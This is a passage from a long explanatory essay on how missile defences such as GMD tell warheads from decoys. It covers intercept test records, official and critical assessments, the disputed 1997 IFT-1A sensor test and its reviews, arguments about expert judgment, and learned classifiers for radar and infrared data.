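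One of the 11 hits is also disputed. In test FTG-02, in September 2006, the kill vehicle struck the mock warhead a glancing blow and did not destroy it. The agency counts this as a success because the kill vehicle hit its target, but Wright does not, because a kill vehicle is meant to destroy the warhead.

The Missile Defense Agency's *FTG-12 (Flight Test Ground-Based Midcourse Defense-12)* (2023) adds one more success, bringing the record to 20 tests, with 12 hits if FTG-02 counts and 11 if it does not. The American Physical Society's figure of 11 out of 20, published in February 2025, matches the count without FTG-02. The Arms Control Association's *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance*, last reviewed in January 2025, gives 12 out of 21 without stating a rule. That figure could come from including a May 2007 test in which the target failed and no interceptor took off, or from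 counting the 2019 salvo as two attempts and not counting FTG-02's glancing blow as a hit.

All these counts put the success rate between 55 and 63 percent, and DOT&E lists no further GMD interception in fiscal year 2025. The rate is a poor measure of discrimination because most of the failures happened before the kill vehicle had anything to choose from. In three tests it never separated from the booster. In two others the interceptor never left its silo, once because of a software problem and once because a support arm failed to retract. In another, the infrared sensor's cooling failed, and a guidance error in the final seconds caused a seventh failure. The agency attributes the remaining failure, in January 2010, to the performance of the kill vehicle and the system's sensors, which is too vague to show whether discrimination played a part.

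The public record contains no clear case of a GMD kill vehicle choosing the wrong object in an intercept test. How impressive this is depends on how hard the choices were.

### The decoys in the tests

Wright's review covers the 18 intercept tests from 1999 to 2018. In seven of them, the kill vehicle hit the mock warhead with at least one decoy present. The agency planned to include decoys in many of the tests, but several interceptors failed early, and in a successful test in 2008 the balloons did not deploy. Two tests in 2006 and 2007 had no decoys because the agency was trying out a new flight path.

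| Test | Balloons | Infrared brightness compared with the mock warhead |
|---|---|---|
| IFT-3 (1999) | One, 2.2 m across | About 6 times as bright |
| IFT-6 and IFT-7 (2001) | One, 1.7 m across | More than 3 times as bright |
| IFT-8 (2002) | One of 1.7 m and two of 0.6 m | Large one about 3 times as bright, small ones a third to a half as bright |
| IFT-9 (2002) | The same three | Large one several times as bright, small ones much dimmer |
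| FTG-06b (2014) | Apparently two | Not published |
| FTG-15 (2017) | Apparently one | Much dimmer |

The spent rocket stage was also in view, and in the early tests it was about three times as bright as the mock warhead. Many of the figures for those tests became public only because of a dispute over the 1997 sensor test. For the two most recent tests in the table, Wright had to rely on videos that the agency and the kill vehicle's manufacturer released.

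The balloons in the early tests were much brighter or much dimmer than the mock warhead, and a closer match would not have required new technology. The brightness of balloons with the same surface and temperature is proportional to the square of their diameter, so the figures in the table imply that a balloon between 0.9 and 1 m across would have been about as bright as the mock warhead. The test planners used balloons much larger and much smaller than this. A matching balloon might still have differed from the warhead in colour or in how its brightness fluctuated, but the kill vehicle could not have used overall brightness to rule it out.

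The kill vehicle also had accurate information about these differences before launch. In IFT-3 it first detected the balloon alone and identified it as the decoy from its appearance, without having to compare the two objects. The following year, in IFT-5, the balloon failed to inflate properly. A television crew filmed General Ronald Kadish, the head of the missile defence programme, as he heard the news. He said the decoy would not look as expected and "this presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect". The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its booster, so the test did not show how serious the problem was. But Kadish's reaction shows that the defence depended on knowing what the decoy would look like.

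Other features of the tests also made the task easier. For every successful test, the agency chose a time when the Sun would light the target brightly against a dark sky. Wright calculates that the warhead, balloon and rocket stage in IFT-6 were far enough apart that the sensor should have lost sight of at least one during the last 70 seconds. All three stayed in view until very late because the target missile had apparently released them in a line pointing towards the approaching kill vehicle. Wright infers this alignment from a Pentagon briefing and an image, and has no such evidence for the other tests.

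In FTG-15 the mock warhead also spun steadily, so its brightness hardly fluctuated. A North Korean warhead might tumble, by accident or by design, which would make its brightness rise and fall. The Pentagon had planned several tests against a tumbling warhead for 2001 and 2002, but had not held one by 2018. Wright argues that the accuracy lost to tumbling would matter little to North Korea because its missiles are already so inaccurate.

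Wright's employer has long opposed the programme, but official documents support the main finding. The Missile Defense Agency's report to Congress on FTG-06b placed the difficulty of discrimination near the "minimum" level. The Pentagon's testing office found that none of the tests from 2010 to 2014 included complex countermeasures, which it defined as penetration aids and target motions such as tumbling. The American Physical Society extends this finding to 2021, but not to FTG-12, whose target carried countermeasures that the Missile Defense Agency has not described. They may have been more demanding than the earlier balloons, which would give the agency a reason to keep them secret.

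Seven correct choices in a row are also a small sample. By the method used earlier for 29 trials, we can be 95 percent confident only that the system chooses correctly more than about 65 percent of the time. That figure applies only to further trials of the same kind, with decoys as distinctive as these and an equally accurate description of them.

### The official verdict and its critics

DOT&E credits GMD with having "demonstrated the capability" to defend the United States against a small number of missiles with ranges above 3,000 km and simple countermeasures, provided the full set of sensors is working. Until June 2017, the office had credited the system with only a limited capability against a small number of simple missiles. It changed its assessment a week after FTG-15, the first test against an intercontinental-class target, which appears to have carried one decoy.

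This finding describes a demonstrated capability, and the office does not publish a probability of success. GMD has never faced several missiles at once in a flight test, so the phrase "a small number" must rest partly on simulation. Only two tests have used targets of intercontinental range. The public summary also does not define a simple countermeasure. Judging by the tests, it is safe to read the term as meaning a decoy that looks different from the warhead in a way the defence already knows.

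In the same review, DOT&E concludes that flight tests, ground tests and detailed simulations have all covered too few realistic countermeasures. Since 2021 the office has warned that adversaries are developing threats faster than the agency is building targets and computer models to represent them. It recommends adjustable models of enemy missiles, so that testers can vary a threat quickly and systematically instead of relying on one version. This would bring testing closer to the problem of unseen decoys, although someone would still have to choose which properties to vary.

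In 2010 Congress asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, for an outside opinion on discrimination. Their report is classified, but the government released a summary in October 2016, which the Federation of American Scientists described. The group found that the Missile Defense Agency had a good record of hitting warheads, but often under conditions that did not challenge its ability to identify them. It also thought that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise could, in principle, produce countermeasures that the defence could not handle "at any reasonable marginal cost".

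JASON did not claim to know that any country had done so, and wrote that much remained to be learned about how practical and effective countermeasures would be. It recommended that an independent agency run a programme of countermeasure tests, and that outside laboratories with full access to the agency's work try to defeat the system as an enemy would. Such a programme would matter more than further tests of the usual kind, because the people who build the defence would no longer also choose the decoys.

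In its 2025 report, the American Physical Society quotes DOT&E's verdict and accepts that GMD may provide some capability against one missile, or a few, with simple countermeasures. But the attack it considers realistic is a salvo of up to ten North Korean missiles with better decoys. It concludes that GMD would probably run out of interceptors against such an attack, and it expects the system's capability to remain low for the next 15 years. DOT&E does not say publicly whether the countermeasures the society expects from North Korea would still count as simple, and the practical value of its verdict depends on the answer.

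The Missile Defense Agency has answered doubts about its testing mainly by arguing that intercept tests are only one part of it. Intercept tests supply data to check computer models, which the agency uses to predict performance in situations it cannot afford to stage. It also runs ground tests, war games and flights that only collect sensor data. It says the testing has given it "confidence in the basic design, effectiveness, and operational capability" of its defences. As evidence, it cites 61 hits in 76 attempts since 2001, a total that combines GMD with two systems against shorter-range missiles.

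There is also a practical case for easy tests. Each GMD test costs $200 million to $300 million, and few spare interceptors are available. In 2013 the agency's director, Admiral James Syring, told a Senate panel that the tests took place in a "controlled, scripted environment" because of the time and money each one takes. Wright acknowledges that they were mainly meant to show that a kill vehicle could hit its target at all, and it makes sense to establish that first. But the United States test-fires its Trident II submarine missile about five times a year, whereas GMD has had 20 intercept tests in 25 years. At that rate, flight tests alone will never provide the hundreds of trials needed for high confidence, so the agency's argument depends on how good its models are.

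The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2018 that the Missile Defense Agency had built its own models of enemy missiles and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them. DOT&E reports that independent reviewers have since approved the Missile Defense Agency's models faster, though significant gaps remain. It also reports that the agency stopped funding a detailed digital simulation of the whole defence in fiscal year 2024 and did not resume funding in 2025. DOT&E judges that nobody can fully assess the defence's effectiveness without such a tool.

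### Combat in Ukraine and the Middle East

Recent wars have tested missile defences far more often than any test range has, and against opponents who were trying to get through, but the missiles were shorter-range. Patriot, an American system that works inside the atmosphere, has intercepted Russian missiles in Ukraine, including the Kinzhal, which Russia describes as hypersonic. In April 2024 the US Navy used its SM-3 interceptor in combat for the first time, against Iranian missiles aimed at Israel. THAAD, which can intercept missiles just inside or outside the atmosphere, helped defend Israel in fiscal year 2025 against missiles from Iran and the Houthi movement in Yemen.

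The American Physical Society gives its fullest figures for the April 2024 attack. Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, and roughly half failed on their own. About ten warheads struck their targets, and perhaps ten more landed too far away for observers to count. The society estimates that American and Israeli defences stopped 60 to 80 percent of the missiles that were still on course.

Neither this account nor DOT&E's review describes decoys travelling with the Iranian missiles, so the interception rate does not measure how well the defence tells warheads from decoys. Some shorter-range missiles also stay in one piece until they land, so the defence has one large object to hit. The evidence from Ukraine is even more limited, because DOT&E reports that it has no access to the US Army's data on how Patriot performed there.

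Even a clear success against decoys in these wars might not carry over to GMD. Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, David's Sling and Arrow-2 intercept their targets within the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind. SM-3 and Israel's Arrow-3 are closer comparisons because they hit their targets in space. But the missiles fired at Israel travelled about 1,000 km at about 3 km per second, whereas GMD's targets would cover 10,000 km or more at over 7 km per second. A kill vehicle that approaches its target faster has less time to compare the objects after detecting them.

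Iran also gave warning of the April attack, so five countries could prepare their sensors and weapons. The defenders could tolerate some warheads getting through, because the warheads were conventional and mostly aimed at air bases. If a defence has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each nuclear warhead, its chance of stopping all ten in a salvo is about 11 percent.

Some of the experience applies to GMD. The TPY-2 radars that tracked large numbers of Iranian and Houthi missiles are the same type as the forward radars GMD relies on, and the same command network carried data between the sensors and weapons. In fiscal year 2025 the Missile Defense Agency extensively analyzed how its systems performed in these engagements. DOT&E calls the work highly valuable and reports that the agency is using it to improve software and choose features for future tests.

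Early claims of combat success have been wrong before. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States reported that Patriot was shooting down Iraqi missiles. A congressional investigation later found little evidence that Patriot had hit more than a few, and had doubts about even those hits.

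## Whether human experts can do it

The computer on a kill vehicle follows rules that people wrote. Parnas doubted that anyone had the expertise to write such rules, and his argument depends on two definitions of artificial intelligence.

Parnas distinguished two definitions of AI. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. He noted that its meaning shifts over time, since people once thought arithmetic required intelligence. AI-2 is a technique in which programmers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and write a program that follows them. A program that recognises speech with Bayesian mathematics is AI-1 but not AI-2.

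Parnas had seen outstanding AI-1 work, but he thought it succeeded through ordinary science. The programmers studied a problem and its physical constraints rather than imitating how people say they solve it. Most of this work applied to only one problem, so he saw no general method that SDI could borrow.

Parnas considered AI-2 dangerous. In his experience, the rules experts give are "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". Programmers add a new rule whenever they find a case the old ones do not cover, and eventually nobody can predict when the program will fail. The one success everybody cited was a program that chose the components of VAX computers. He thought an ordinary algorithm could do that job, and he had read that the program had become a nightmare to maintain.

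At the end of this argument, he wrote that parts of SDI had no human experts at all, and gave telling warheads from decoys as his example. Expert systems, as AI-2 programs were called, at least dealt with problems that some people could solve, but programmers have no rules to collect for a task that nobody can do.

This is a strong objection to AI-2 but a weak one to AI-1. Nobody can look at a radar echo and say where an object will land to within 100 m, but a computer can calculate it because physicists know the equations of motion. A program that estimates mass from cooling would not imitate an expert either, nor would one that learns from examples, although someone has to know the right answer for each example. Against programs that do not imitate experts, Parnas needed his other argument, that the defence would not know what the enemy's warheads and decoys were like.

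### Replies in 1985

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", drafted a reply within a month of Parnas's resignation. His *Computing for SDI* (1985) argues that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex program from being reliable. Programmers could test the software in simulations more demanding than a real attack and prove parts of it correct mathematically. He also wrote that an imperfect defence could still deter an attack, and that the attacker's decoys would also depend on programs that were hard to debug.

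One version of the draft cites AT&T's electronic telephone exchanges. Their software had about 10 million instructions, the number an official panel had estimated for SDI, and it worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested the whole system end to end. This is a fair answer to the claim that large programs cannot work the first time. The example is less helpful on decoys, because telephone engineers knew what a correct connection was and callers were not trying to deceive the exchange.

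McCarthy acknowledged that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons. He thought nobody could yet say what the computers had to do, because that depended on which devices the defence would use to detect missiles and tell them from decoys. He does not discuss in the draft whether any human experts could tell them apart.

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, published its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) in December. It concluded that the software was feasible if the designers kept the system simple and decentralised, so that tests of a small part would show how the whole would perform. The group agreed with Parnas that software research would not produce a breakthrough. It did not expect anyone to write 10 million lines without an error, and it wanted a system that would keep working despite some errors.

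The group also recommended research into programs that report the uncertainty in their results. A count of 600 missile launches could justify activating the defence if the margin of error is 4, but should make a commander doubt the sensors if it is 400. Discrimination software could likewise report the probability that each object is a warhead instead of labelling it a warhead or a decoy.

The group noted that telling decoys from warheads in midcourse would be "obviously advantageous" and that the SDI office was researching the problem. If the research failed, the two would become distinguishable on re-entry. Waiting until then was reasonable for a defence with several layers, but it left the last layer as little as 40 seconds to act.

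The two sides were also judging SDI by different standards. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, reports that Parnas took literally President Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport group, regarded any progress towards that goal as a major accomplishment. A judge who is right three times out of four would be useful by Cohen's standard but not by Parnas's.

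### Designing, analysing and judging live

Parnas asked about people who "look at missiles in ballistic flight", but no single job in missile defence consists of this. The work involves three skills, and a person who has one may not have the others.

Physicists and engineers at military laboratories and contractors design the discriminants. They decide what to measure, predict how a warhead and various decoys should appear, and write the comparison into software. They have years to do this. They are experts in the physics, but the failed predictions of infrared brightness in the 1980s show that they did not always know how real objects would appear in space.

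Other specialists, or sometimes the same ones, analyse recordings after a flight. They can replay the data, correct for a faulty sensor and try several methods. If their own side launched the objects, they usually know which one was the warhead.

Judging objects live is the skill closest to what Parnas described. The judge has minutes at most, cannot correct a faulty sensor afterwards and does not know in advance which object is the warhead. In GMD, software does most of the judging. The soldiers at the consoles monitor the attack and decide whether to launch interceptors, how many to launch and at which missile. They can consider the computer's assessment of the objects, but public accounts of the system do not describe them picking out a warhead by eye. After launch, the kill vehicle's computer makes the final choice of which object to hit.

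A soldier can be an expert at running the defence without being able to tell a warhead from a decoy. Good launch decisions depend on knowing the rules of engagement, the number of interceptors left and the signs of a malfunction.

### When experience produces reliable judgment

Research in other fields suggests when people can learn to make good quick judgments. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying experts' errors, and Gary Klein, known for studying the successes of firefighters and military commanders, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain stable cues linked to the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

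They give the example of experienced nurses in newborn intensive care, who could often recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test confirmed it. The signs of infection are much the same from one baby to the next, a nurse sees many babies, and the test result soon shows whether the nurse was right. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew, but careful interviews revealed the cues they used, including some that were not in the medical literature. So despite Parnas's distrust, experts' rules can be worth collecting when the experts have had a chance to learn them.

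The cues that distinguish warheads from other objects are only partly stable. The physics does not change, but an analyst has to learn how an object's appearance relates to its identity, and an attacker can alter that relationship. The cues are probably more stable for ordinary debris. An analyst who has watched many flights of one type of missile might well learn how its spent stage tumbles, though that knowledge would no longer apply if the attacker broke the stage up.

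Operators get little practice at telling warheads from decoys. A nurse on such a ward probably cares for more babies in a year than GMD has had intercept tests in 25 years, and only some of those tests included decoys. Simulators can present thousands of attacks, but only with decoys their programmers thought of.

A defender gets good feedback from its own test flights but rarely from foreign ones. In a nuclear attack, an explosion would promptly show that a warhead had got through, but not which of the objects it had been, and this feedback would come too late to use.

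A person could therefore plausibly become good at recognising familiar objects from repeated test flights. Recognising decoys that an enemy has kept secret meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein also found that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, so an operator's certainty about an object would not have given the defence the kind of confidence Parnas wanted.

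These conditions apply to intuition, not calculation. A physicist can calculate an object's mass from how fast it cools without having seen hundreds of similar objects, but has to be right about its surface and insulation.

### Experts and simple rules

Even where experts have useful knowledge, a simple formula often applies it better. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts. Grove and colleagues' *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) compared the two in 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 percent.

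One reason is that people may judge the same evidence differently on different days. Suppose a discriminant has a K-factor of 3, and a person applies the right rule but misreads each object by a random amount, typically half a standard deviation. The extra variation reduces K to 3/√1.25, or 2.7. If the defence accepts 5 percent leakage, the share of decoys mistaken for warheads rises from 8.8 to 15 percent. With 20 decoys, the defence would shoot at three of them on average instead of fewer than two.

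People do better than a formula when they know something it leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, and an observer who learns that he has broken his leg should overrule it. Similarly, when the decoy balloon failed to inflate in GMD's test IFT-5, a person who knew about the fault could have revised the description of the decoy, whereas a program with the old description would have kept searching for a round balloon. But somebody has to notice the fault in time to act on it.

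None of this shows that formulas can recognise unseen decoys. Researchers could compare people and formulas in those 136 studies because they later learned the patients' outcomes. Without known outcomes, nobody can fit a reliable formula or tell whether an expert is better.

To test directly how well people can tell warheads from decoys, researchers would give them recordings of both without saying which was which, and score their answers. If each recording contained one warhead and nine decoys, guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Some decoys would have to be of types the participants had never seen, and a program would have to classify the same recordings for comparison. Military laboratories may have run such experiments and kept the results secret, since an enemy could learn from the scores which decoys worked. The 1961 Soviet trial, in which operators reportedly picked out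 inflatable decoys, is much weaker evidence than such an experiment would be.

### The sensor flight of 1997

A long dispute over one American test shows how experts perform when they have recorded data and plenty of time. On 24 June 1997, in Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), a rocket carried an infrared sensor past a mock warhead and nine decoys. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the sensor could not distinguish some objects from the mock warhead in this test or in a later fly-past test. The contractors reported that it could.

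Boeing was responsible for the sensor, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the discrimination software. The sensor recorded the objects and sent the data to the ground, where engineers ran the software after the flight. For each object, the software reduced the infrared signal to a few features and compared them with the features that TRW's simulations predicted for the warhead and each decoy. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW reported that the software ranked the mock warhead first.

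The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, later examined this claim. Its report *Missile Defense* (2002) describes serious faults in the sensor. The detectors ran at temperatures 20 to 30 percent higher than intended, and electrical noise from the power supply appeared in the data as objects that did not exist. The automatic tracking software was not ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects through the data by hand. The engineer's skill was useful here, but manual tracking would have been too slow for a kill vehicle approaching its target.

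In their first reports, in August 1997, the contractors called the test a success and the sensor's performance excellent. In April 1998 they disclosed in writing that TRW had used only about a third of the recorded signals. It had left out most of the early data, recorded while the sensor's temperature was fluctuating, and some from the last seconds. Officials told GAO that the contractors had explained this in meetings in August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of it.

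The last seconds mattered because the software had begun to rank one decoy higher just before the objects started to leave the sensor's view. The contractors warned in December 1997 that the software might select that decoy if the same thing happened in a later interception. TRW then changed the model that produced the reference data, as engineers often do after an experiment, and with the new data the software gave the mock warhead more weight and selected it. The engineers already knew which object was the mock warhead, so the improved result was weak evidence that the software would identify a warhead in a new test.

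### Schwartz's allegations and the two reviews

Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer, joined TRW in September 1995 and helped test a planned addition to the software called the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor. A Kalman filter estimates something that changes, such as the rise and fall of an object's brightness, by repeatedly making a prediction and correcting it with the next measurement. In February 1996 Schwartz told TRW that the filter could not extract the features needed to identify the objects, and demanded that the company tell the Defense Department. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued the company for making false claims to the government, and later added its reports on IFT-1A to the case.

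Nichols Research Corporation, which already advised the missile defence programme, reviewed the software first. Nichols ran 48 simulated attacks, and for each one Boeing's requirements set a minimum probability of selecting the warhead. The software met the requirements in 45 attacks, a pass rate of 94 percent, but this is not the rate at which it chose correctly.

The simulated attacks were also easy. Nichols gave the software perfect information about how every warhead and decoy would appear, and used only the simple threats that the Defense Department expected before 2010. The decoys in IFT-1A were more complex, so Nichols did not include them. Nichols had also planned to run the software on the real flight data, but said it lacked the resources. Its engineers, however, told GAO that they could have done the work within two weeks of receiving all the information they needed.

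The criminal investigator on Schwartz's case doubted that Nichols was independent enough, so the programme office asked the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing group of scientists from government-funded research centres, to do a second review within two months. The team wrote its own versions of the main parts of the software and tested them on flight data that Boeing and TRW had already processed. It built its reference data from the results of 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations.

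In January 1999 the team reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, and that its own results were essentially the same as TRW's. But the team called the software fragile, because performance could fall sharply if the reference data did not closely match the real objects. GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim about the flight. Nichols had not used the flight data, and the team had relied on the contractors' processing and simulations.

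The Justice Department decided in March 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit. A court dismissed the case in 2003, partly because the Defense Department refused to release classified documents.

### Postol's objections

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, learned of Schwartz's claims, did his own analysis, and wrote to the White House in May 2000 that the simplest decoys could defeat the system. GAO's second *Missile Defense* report (2002) reviews his charges. He alleged that the objects in IFT-1A had no differences the sensor could have used to identify the warhead, and that the programme office and its contractors had hidden this by tampering with the data and the analysis.

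Postol's main technical objection concerned coning, a wobble that changes the surface a warhead presents to the sensor and so should make its brightness rise and fall at a regular rate. In *Misinterpretation of the IFT-1A Experiment Due to Tampering With the Data*, he argued that the analysts had wrongly assumed only the warhead would vary this way, and that the signals from the nine objects they studied showed no regular variation. According to Postol, the contractors had left out the tenth object, a partly inflated balloon, because it looked more like the expected warhead than the actual warhead did. He also accused the review team of restarting its analysis at a moment when the warhead happened to be bright.

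Postol also claimed that the programme had cut the number of decoys in later tests to hide the sensor's weakness. Officials told GAO that they had followed the advice of an outside panel, which thought that hitting a warhead was difficult enough for early tests without adding decoys. After officials and contractors debated the matter, the programme manager settled on a single large balloon as the decoy. Either account could explain the easy decoys in the tests that followed, and the panel's advice does not rule out other motives on the manager's part.

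The FBI investigated and found no basis for the charge that anyone had altered data. It called the question of whether the system could tell warheads from decoys a "dispute among scientists".

GAO found that the contractors had disclosed the test's main results and limitations to the government. It did not decide whether the software worked, and noted that nobody had independently verified the contractors' claim that the objects had distinguishable features. Sensor specialists whom GAO hired from Utah State University found that the heat had reduced the sensor's detection range by only about 7 percent but had made brightness measurements particularly imprecise in one of the two infrared bands. This imprecision is a more serious problem for discrimination than for detection, because the software had to compare the objects' brightness to tell them apart.

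Postol made the cooling failure part of his case in slides from March 2002, *A Summary of Technical Findings that Result from the Cooling System Failure* (Postol, 2002). A critic suggested that this failure was GAO's main finding. GAO rejected this and repeated that its main finding was that the contractors had disclosed the test's results and limitations.

### What the experts disagreed about

Two members of the review team worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Postol's complaints led MIT to open an inquiry into their work. The inquiry recommended a full investigation, which the Defense Department eventually assigned to Brendan Godfrey, a physicist who directed the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Godfrey had access to the classified records, reviewed more than 160 documents and drew on interviews with 49 people. In *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory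 Members* (2007), he found no misconduct, but his account shows why the experts had reached such different conclusions.

They disagreed first about which data to count. The review team had analysed 17 seconds of data. Some critics thought as many as 11 more seconds were usable, and that the software would have ended up choosing a decoy if TRW had included them. The two Lincoln scientists replied that a kill vehicle would have chosen its target before those seconds began. An analysis for Godfrey found about seven more useful seconds. The software still ranked the warhead first during that time, although its estimate for one decoy rose considerably near the end. A retired scientist who had worked on TRW's analysis suggested the rise came from the objects' rapid movement across the sensor's view.

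Godfrey thought the choice of 17 seconds was partly a matter of professional judgment, but that the team could have learned more from the extra seven seconds. His finding favours TRW on the narrow question of which object ranked first. It gives less support to the claim that the software could reliably tell the objects apart, because one decoy was moving closer to the warhead in the ranking as the usable data ran out.

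The experts had also seen different evidence on whether the brightness varied regularly. Postol had apparently relied on published graphs of the signal's power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency, and saw no dominant frequency. Godfrey's review of the sensor data found a dominant frequency that was not obvious in those graphs. A specialist then checked the team's software and reproduced some of its calculations. This is fairly strong evidence against Postol on that point, but outsiders cannot check it because much of the material is classified. TRW had removed the Kalman filter from its main software before the flight, so finding a dominant frequency does not settle whether that software worked.

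Another argument was about a sudden jump in the software's ranking, which the criminal investigator thought happened because TRW had restarted the calculation to get a better answer. The review team said the jump occurred when the software began to use an additional feature, and Godfrey's examination of the data supported this. He was less certain why TRW's predictions for several objects had changed between its first two reports. TRW blamed an error in a part of the program that filled gaps in the data. Godfrey found this mostly plausible but said that only repeating the simulations could confirm it.

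Some of those involved had reasons to prefer one answer. Schwartz stood to receive a share of any money the government recovered, and Godfrey criticised the investigator for relying mainly on a scientist with a strong interest in the outcome. On the other side, GAO noted that critics might see the review team as insiders, because its members came from research centres that already advised the programme. A GAO staff member later accused the agency of suppressing evidence against the contractor, which GAO denied. Godfrey worked for the Defense Department, and his adviser, the retired executive Norman Augustine, had past ties to several of the organisations involved. These interests increase the value of a test in which the analysts did not know the answer, though they do not show who was right.

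The experts also meant different things by success. TRW claimed that in the flight its software had ranked one mock warhead first among a set of objects, using prior data on their features. Postol was asking whether the defence could withstand simple decoys in general, so he and TRW could both be right. Godfrey thought official statements that the flight had demonstrated discrimination were "overly broad" and not fully supported by the data.

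The disagreement was narrower on the software's need for accurate information about the objects. Nichols and the review team both found that the software depended heavily on knowing in advance how the objects would appear. Mike Munn, Lockheed's chief scientist for missile defence in the 1980s, told GAO that warheads and decoys in space probably do look different in infrared, but that scientists might not fully understand the differences or be able to predict them. He said that reliable discrimination requires accurate predictions.

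The review team made one prediction that a later flight could have tested, which was that TRW's software would pick the right target in the first intercept attempt, IFT-3, if the objects deployed as planned. Before that test, Boeing became the programme's lead contractor and chose a rival kill vehicle built by Raytheon. When GAO published its findings in 2002, the Pentagon and the contractors told the Los Angeles Times that the report was irrelevant because the programme now used a different design.

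## Classifiers that learn from data

TRW's engineers chose which features of an object's brightness their software would compare. A learned classifier is a program that instead finds useful features itself, from correctly labeled examples.

### From rules to neural networks

In the 1980s engineers usually built discrimination software around the bell curves behind the K-factor, so an attacker could defeat it by making the curves overlap. Some designers of defences against shorter-range missiles later proposed adding a program with a database of likely countermeasures and the signals each should produce. The program would use the first measurements to estimate which countermeasures the missile was carrying, and the sensors would then concentrate on the discriminants that could still separate them from the warhead. This might save time, but only against countermeasures in the database.

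By 2000 several American contractors were each writing their own discrimination software. Cole (2000), in *Strategic Weapons*, reports that the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, the forerunner of the Missile Defense Agency, wanted to combine this work in a single program called Hercules, which would let a company building one interceptor use a breakthrough from a company building another.

Academic researchers combined physics with statistical classifiers. Persico's method, in *Novel classification algorithm for ballistic target based on HRRP frame*, starts with radar measurements over one full turn of an object. As the object rotates, each reflecting point moves towards and away from the radar, tracing a wave on a plot of distance against time. The inverse Radon transform, also used in medical scanners, turns each wave back into a point. The method then reduces the picture to a few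 numbers that should change little with the object's size, its rotation speed or when the recording began, and a classifier compares these numbers. In the simulated data, the warheads coned while the decoys tumbled.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) describes the common types of classifier. A support vector machine draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of examples. A decision tree is a chain of if-then rules, much like those in an expert system, but an algorithm learns the rules and thresholds from data, so no expert has to supply them. With a neural network, the algorithm also learns which features to measure. *Research progress on radar target recognition of ballistic missile* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly divides its subject into traditional methods and deep learning,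 which uses neural networks with many layers.

DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* reports that Advanced Object Classification, the upgrade for the American early-warning radars, includes 37 algorithms and involves machine learning. The agency wants the next version to have a classification database that it can change without sending the software back to the developer. Knowledge of a new decoy could then be used sooner, but someone would still have to learn about the decoy first. The article gives no accuracy figures.

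### How a neural network classifies an object

One example is the network that Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) designed in *Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification of Ground-Based Infrared Radiant-Intensity Sequences*. They simulated infrared observations of space objects from a mountain 3.2 km high. From 100 km away, even a fairly large object may fill only one pixel (*Estimating Shape and Micro-Motion Parameter of Rotationally Symmetric Space Objects*), so the network's input is a list of brightness readings instead of a picture. Each list has 2,000 readings, taken 25 times a second for 80 seconds.

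The program first rescales each list so that its lowest reading is 0 and its highest is 1. This removes the object's overall brightness and leaves only the pattern of rises and falls.

The network then detects features with filters, which are short lists of weights. It multiplies each of 149 consecutive readings by the corresponding weight in a filter, adds the results, moves along by one reading and repeats. The total is high wherever the readings resemble the filter's pattern. Later layers apply more filters to the results of earlier ones, until each value depends on up to 1,381 of the original readings, or about 55 seconds of observation. That covers several turns of even the slowest objects in the simulation, which take ten seconds to turn once.

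Recordings may begin at different points in a wobble, so the network also learns to line up similar stages. It then summarises how strongly and how abruptly the features vary in each stage, producing 512 numbers that describe the object.

From these numbers the network calculates a score, o, for each possible class. It converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(class k) = e^(oₖ) / (e^(o₁) + e^(o₂) + … )

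For example, if the scores for warhead, decoy and debris are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 84, 11 and 4 percent.

The network's 18.3 million weights start as random numbers, so at first its probabilities are meaningless. For each training example, the program calculates a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. The penalty is 0.1 if p was 90 percent and 4.6 if p was 1 percent. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this many times. Every step uses the correct answers, but nobody specifies which patterns the network should rely on.

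A network this large could memorise its training examples, so researchers have to test it on examples it has not seen. Wang and colleagues used 3,584 recordings for training, 768 to choose the best version of the network and 768 for the final test. They reported the overall accuracy and how often the network confused each class with each of the others. A defence would need those confusion rates, because mistaking a warhead for a decoy is far worse than mistaking one kind of debris for another.

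Radar classifiers work in much the same way. *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* uses images of how the Doppler shift changes over time. Coning and tumbling produce different patterns in these images.

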